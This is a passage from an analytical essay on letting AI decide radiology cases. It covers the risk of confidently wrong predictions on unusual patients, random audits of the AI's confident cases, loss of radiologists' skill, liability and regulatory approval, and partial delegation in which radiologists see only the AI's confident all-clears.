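A policy based only on the AI's prediction is weakest when the AI is confidently wrong. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 patients a 2% probability of disease, and 20 of them are ill, so its predictions are accurate on average. But 50 of the patients have anatomy that was rare in its training data, and 10 of those 50 (20%) are ill. The hospital would let the AI decide all 1,000 cases, so no doctor would look at these patients' images and have the chance to overrule it.

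According to the essay, physicians still matched or beat AI in a few recent studies, including on cases with atypical features. But AI doesn't necessarily handle rare diseases badly, as the results for RareLens and PULSE showed. An AI is most likely to fail on patients unlike those in its training data, whether or not their disease is rare.

A hospital could reduce the danger by also assigning cases according to the type of scanner and the patient's age, anatomy and previous surgery. It could also send a random sample of the AI's confident cases to a radiologist. In the example, a sample of 100 would include about five of the unusual patients, one of whom would probably be ill. One month's sample might be too small to reveal the pattern, but a year's samples would be enough.

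### Loss of skill

Doctors who rely on AI may become worse at working without it. According to Medical Economics, researchers have documented this decline among endoscopists exposed to AI-assisted colonoscopy. The essay treats this as a reason to expect more from autonomous AI than from doctors assisted by AI.

The colonoscopy finding could equally be a reason to limit automation. Delegation requires radiologists who can read the hardest images without AI, and they may lose that skill if they spend years reading with AI help. Reading the difficult cases without AI would preserve some of their practice, but they would see few normal images and might start to find disease too often. New radiologists would have to learn without the easy cases they now start with. The finding can't be used to estimate how large these effects would be in radiology, because endoscopists search a moving picture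 while they steer the instrument.

Radiologists' skill also matters if the AI stops working properly, for example after a hospital buys a new scanner. A hospital could include some routine images in each radiologist's work and track her unassisted accuracy from year to year. This would take some of the time that delegation is meant to save.

### Liability and approval

Liability could change which cases a hospital automates. Suppose that in the example at the start of this section, courts award more for a disease missed by the AI alone than for one missed by a radiologist. When the AI's prediction is close to 0%, the AI costs $10 per patient and the next cheapest option costs $30, so the hospital would still let the AI decide unless a miss by the AI cost it at least three times as much as a miss by a radiologist. Higher damages would discourage automation mainly where the AI is only slightly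 better than the alternatives.

Existing approvals are a more immediate obstacle, since most cover tools that only support a clinician. Agarwal and colleagues report that 55 companies offered 119 AI products for radiology in 2020, and that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 46 of them. The essay also lists regulation, liability and payment rules as barriers to testing autonomous AI on real patients. So regulators lack some of the evidence they would need to approve autonomous AI, partly because their own rules make that evidence hard to collect.

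A hospital could still use part of the delegation policy while a radiologist reads every image. It could show her the AI's confident all-clears, which helped the radiologists in the experiment, and hide the uncertain predictions, which misled them. This might not work for every task. When people made all the decisions in the fact-checking experiment, those who saw every AI probability were 3.5 points more accurate than those who saw none. A signal with only three levels worked just as well.
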